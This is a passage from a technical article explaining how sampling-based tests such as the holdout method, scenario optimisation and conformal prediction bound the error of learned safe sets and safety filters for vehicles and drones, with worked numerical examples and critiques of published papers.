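Statisticians call this the holdout method, because the test samples play no part in building the set. The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables, the size of the network or the equations of motion. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) recommend the method for sets of any form, including those represented by neural networks, in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*. They estimated which states a simulated quadrotor with six state variables could reach in five seconds. With 1,000 runs for fitting and 2,000 for testing,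 the holdout method gave a bound of 1.9% in less than a minute. An older method that used all 3,000 runs for fitting gave 5.1% and took five and a half hours.

### What the probability ranges over

A statement such as "99% safe" can refer to four different things:

- The draw of test samples. The 99.9% confidence belongs here. If a set is more than 1% bad, at most one test in a thousand will come out clean by luck.
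- The share of states in the set. The 1% belongs here. It is the chance that a state drawn in the same way as the test samples is bad.
- One episode. This is the chance that a whole run of the task, with the learning policy in charge, ends in a failure.
- One time step. This is the chance of an error at a single control step, which adds up over a run.

The test bounds only the second quantity, and its confidence level refers to the first. For example, if distances range up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, and the learned set requires one metre less than the true stopping distance, the bad states form a strip that makes up about 1% of the set. A test with 100,000 samples would find about 1,000 of these states and correctly bound their share of the set at about 1.1%.

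The policy can crash in every run even though this share is small and the statistical statement is true, as with the learned value function whose boundary lay 20 centimetres too close to the wall. If the reward favours reaching the wall quickly, the policy learns to drive at 10 m/s until the filter intervenes 9 metres from the wall, which is too late to avoid a crash.

The two probabilities are related only if the policy's states resemble the test states. Suppose the policy is at most κ times as likely as the tester to be in any given region when the backup takes over. Then the chance that the backup takes over in a bad state is at most κ·ε. Here the policy always ends up in a strip that contains only one in a hundred test states, so κ is about 100 and the bound is useless.

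To bound the share of episodes that fail, a tester has to sample whole episodes, running the final policy and filter together from realistic starting states. If 688 such runs finish without a failure, at most 1% of episodes fail, again with 99.9% confidence. Each run counts as one sample, however many steps it has, because its steps depend on each other. In the example, the first run would have exposed the problem.

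### Where the dimension returns

A region that fills a small share of a high-dimensional set can still be wide. In a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball with 1% of the volume has a radius of 0.1 in two dimensions but 0.68 in twelve. Dietrich and colleagues use this fact to show how badly a constraint can fail despite a good test result. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and a share ε of the states in an n-dimensional set are bad, the worst violation can reach L·ε^(1/n). Limiting the worst violation to γ using only samples and L takes at least about (L/γ)ⁿ samples, the same exponential growth as for a grid.

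Running 6,905 braking trials on a real vehicle at one a minute would take 115 hours, and each failure could damage the vehicle. Testers therefore use a simulator, so the resulting guarantee applies to the simulator rather than the vehicle. Drawing the samples can also take a lot of computation. Testers usually draw states from a box around the set and discard those outside it. If the set fills a millionth of the box, each sample takes about a million draws.

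### Correcting a learned level set

If a learned set fails the test, its boundary can be moved. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this for DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin that trains a value network on the reachability equation. The network V̂ also supplies a controller, which always steers towards higher values. Their procedure has four steps:

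1. Draw N states at random from the region with V̂ > δ, starting with δ = −∞, which includes every state.
2. Roll out the controller from each state.
3. If any rollout fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failed states and return to step 1 with a fresh batch.
4. If none fails, stop. The corrected safe set consists of the states with V̂ > δ.

Suppose the network has learned d − v²/12 for the wall, for speeds up to 20 m/s. Its error is largest at 20 m/s, where unsafe states have learned values of up to 6.7 metres. With enough samples, δ rises to almost 6.7. Because the same δ applies at every speed, the error at 20 m/s shrinks the safe set everywhere. The corrected set requires about 15 metres at 10 m/s, where 10 would be enough, and even a parked vehicle must be about 6.7 metres from the wall.

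The statistical argument comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition on sampled ones and bounds the chance that a new sample violates it. For convex problems, a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + n),

where n counts the numbers that the optimiser may adjust. Only δ is adjustable here, so n = 1 whatever the number of state variables. With ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives N = 75,683. A single test of a fixed set would need about half as many. The surplus is useful because the procedure tests several sets in turn, each with a fresh batch. A set that is more than 0.1% bad passes a batch of this size with a probability of only about 10⁻³³, so a few extra attempts make no practical difference.

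Lin and Bansal first applied the correction to a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circular obstacle. They deliberately trained one network for 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. The procedure stopped after four batches, and three of a million further samples from the corrected set failed. The network's errors were mostly near one heading, but the correction removed safe states at every heading. Correcting ten groups of states separately, according to the error a second network predicted for them, increased the safe volume by 35%.

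For the fully trained network, δ was slightly negative, so the correction enlarged the safe set. For three cars that had to avoid each other (nine variables), the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Five of a million further samples failed there, and the result was the same for a rocket landing with six variables.

### Accepting a few failures

In the first procedure, a single failed sample can move the boundary, however rare such failures are. A second paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), keeps the boundary where it is, counts the failures k and calculates ε from the formula for k failures. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, apparently measured as a fraction of all states considered.

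This trade stops working when failures are common. Lin and Bansal added no-go zones to the rocket landing and required ε ≤ 0.01%. No level of the learned function met that requirement, so the certified set was empty. The statistical method worked correctly, since it can only select from the learned function's level sets.

They then retrained the network to predict the margins observed in rollouts, weighting errors that overestimated a state's safety a thousand times as heavily as errors that underestimated it. They tested the new level sets against the same requirement. The safe volume rose from 0 to 0.19 for the rocket with no-go zones, from 0.334 to 0.366 for the rocket without them, and from 0.782 to 0.800 for the three cars.

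### Conformal prediction and a disputed step

Split conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee by ranking. Suppose a tester records the worst margin in each of N rollouts and then draws one more state in the same way. The new margin is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore falls below the (k + 1)-th lowest recorded margin with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1), if the tester chose k in advance. For N = 688 and k = 0, this probability is 0.15%.

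That figure is an average over all possible test draws, so it has no separate confidence level. For a single draw, the share of states above the limit follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Lin and Bansal use this distribution for the three cars, where 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts failed, and conclude with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They also show that the conformal calculation gives the same inequality for ε as scenario optimisation.

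Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, object that Lin and Bansal set the conformal error rate from the number of failures they observed, although the theorem requires a rate fixed beforehand. For example, if 1% of a learned safe set is actually unsafe, about one in a thousand tests of 688 samples will find no failures, and anyone who then sets the error rate at 0.15% underestimates the risk almost sevenfold.

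The objection is more to the derivation than to the numbers. The holdout method gives the same inequality and allows any number of failures, as long as the set was fixed before the test. A valid conformal version has to divide β among all possible failure counts, which loosens the bound. In an oscillator example with 1,500 test samples, the conformal bound averaged 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for the holdout method. The holdout method is therefore the better choice for a finished set. For adjusting the set, Dietrich and colleagues recommend scenario optimisation with a single adjustable number, because it gives an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples than conformal prediction.

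### Global and local tests in a drone race

A correction applied everywhere discards many safe states, so Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, add local tests while the system runs. Their simulated drone has to overtake an opponent before a gate while staying out of the opponent's downwash. The system has twelve state variables, which are the positions and velocities of both drones.

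Before the race, the method draws 158 pairs of nearby starting states and applies the same commands to both members of each pair. It uses the largest distance between paired runs at each time step in place of a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If a simulated run from one state meets the constraints with enough margin to cover this distance, the method certifies the states around that state and includes them in the global region.

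When the drone is outside this region, the method places a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and runs simulations from 158 states sampled in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude those states and samples a new batch. The learned policy flies the drone inside either kind of certified region. Elsewhere, a planner that compares many simulated action sequences tries to steer the drone back.

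Smith and colleagues chose ε = 10% and a confidence of 99.9% to keep the sample count small enough for use in flight. The global theorem bounds the chance that a sampled state is both unsafe and certified, but it does not bound the fraction of certified states that are unsafe to the same 10%. If only a fifth of the sampled states were certified, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the bound.

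The sample count also seems too low for the global theorem, which requires the distance bound to hold at every step of a rollout at once. The 158 samples are enough for only one adjustable number, and with one for each of the 30 steps, the same formula gives about 740 samples. The local test doesn't have this problem. It repeatedly shrinks a ball, and Smith and colleagues leave a proof for this procedure to future work. However, a ball that is more than 10% bad passes 158 samples with a probability of less than 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 in 100 million, so the test can be repeated many times with little risk of accepting such a ball.

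In simulations from 500 starting states, the full method succeeded more often than the alternatives, which included planners with barrier-function filters and the learned policy alone. Smith and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover the states the drone encounters in flight, so the success rate is empirical evidence separate from the bounds. Speed is also an obstacle, because a decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

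### Adjusting the filter during a run

Conformal prediction assumes that the order of the samples doesn't matter. Successive states of a vehicle approaching a wall violate this assumption because its distance from the wall keeps shrinking. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which uses a version of conformal prediction for data that arrive in sequence.

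The filter predicts the safety value of the policy's action and recalculates it one step later from the new observation. It records how much each prediction overestimated the recalculated value. The next action's predicted value must exceed a threshold raised by q, a quantile of these past errors; otherwise the learned safe policy takes over. If the latest error exceeds q, the filter moves to a higher quantile, which makes it more cautious. If not, it lowers the quantile slightly.

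The size of these adjustments fixes the long-run error rate. With a target of α = 20% and a learning rate of λ = 0.05, the filter lowers its permitted error level by 0.04 after an error and raises it by 0.01 after a correct step. Four correct steps therefore offset one error. If the permitted level falls below zero, q becomes infinite and the safe policy acts, which by definition counts as no error. After T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

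(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (T·λ),

where α₁ is the initial level. For α₁ = 0.2, this is 17/T. Over 1,000 steps, at most 21.7% can be errors. Braking from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, and over so few the bound allows an error at every one.

The guarantee also applies to the learned value, not to collisions. If the learned margin places the wall one metre too far away, every value is one metre too high. The values are still consistent with one another, so the filter records no errors and the vehicle hits the wall. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value usually accompany real changes in safety, and they call the result a soft guarantee.

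ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that navigates from overhead images. With random changes to both speed and steering, the learned value was below its limit for an average of 2.4 of about 600 steps per run, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. In a harder navigation task with 1,000 steps per run, it was below the limit for 140 steps with the fixed filter and 36 with ACoFi at α = 20%. The policy reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter. Without a filter, it reached 5.9, but the value was below its limit for 287 steps. These counts show that ACoFi keeps the learned value above its limit more often, but they don't measure how many collisions it prevents.

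### What invalidates a test result

A holdout result applies to one set, one controller, one way of drawing states and one version of the dynamics.

Retraining the value network creates a new set, which needs a new test with fresh samples. Reusing the old samples can be badly misleading, because the network could learn to exclude exactly the sampled states that failed and leave the rest of the set unchanged. It would then pass the old test with no failures, while the share of failing states in the set stayed practically the same.

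Drawing fresh samples for each test is not enough if the tester keeps retraining until a test finds no failures. With 688 samples per test, a set that is 1% bad has about a 0.1% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts is almost 10%. Dividing β by the number of attempts corrects for this, and for 100 attempts it raises the number of samples per test from 688 to 1,146.

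If engineers retrain only the task policy, the bound on the share of bad states remains valid because the rollouts used the backup controller. A bound on episodes becomes invalid, since the new policy may brake later or drive faster and so enter the bad states more often. A new distribution of starting states also invalidates the episode bound, even without retraining. If the factor κ can be bounded, it limits how much either change can increase the risk per episode.

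A change in the dynamics can make safe states unsafe. Suppose the learned set is exactly right for braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road, so it contains no unsafe states and passes every test. If a damp road reduces braking to 4 m/s², 3.8% of the set becomes unsafe, counting distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s. More samples from the dry road would not reveal these unsafe states.

The number of rollouts grows in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend directly on the number of state variables. The drone race, with twelve state variables, is the largest system here with an explicit state description. To reach that size, Smith and colleagues accepted a 10% error rate and gave up any guarantee for the particular state the drone is in.
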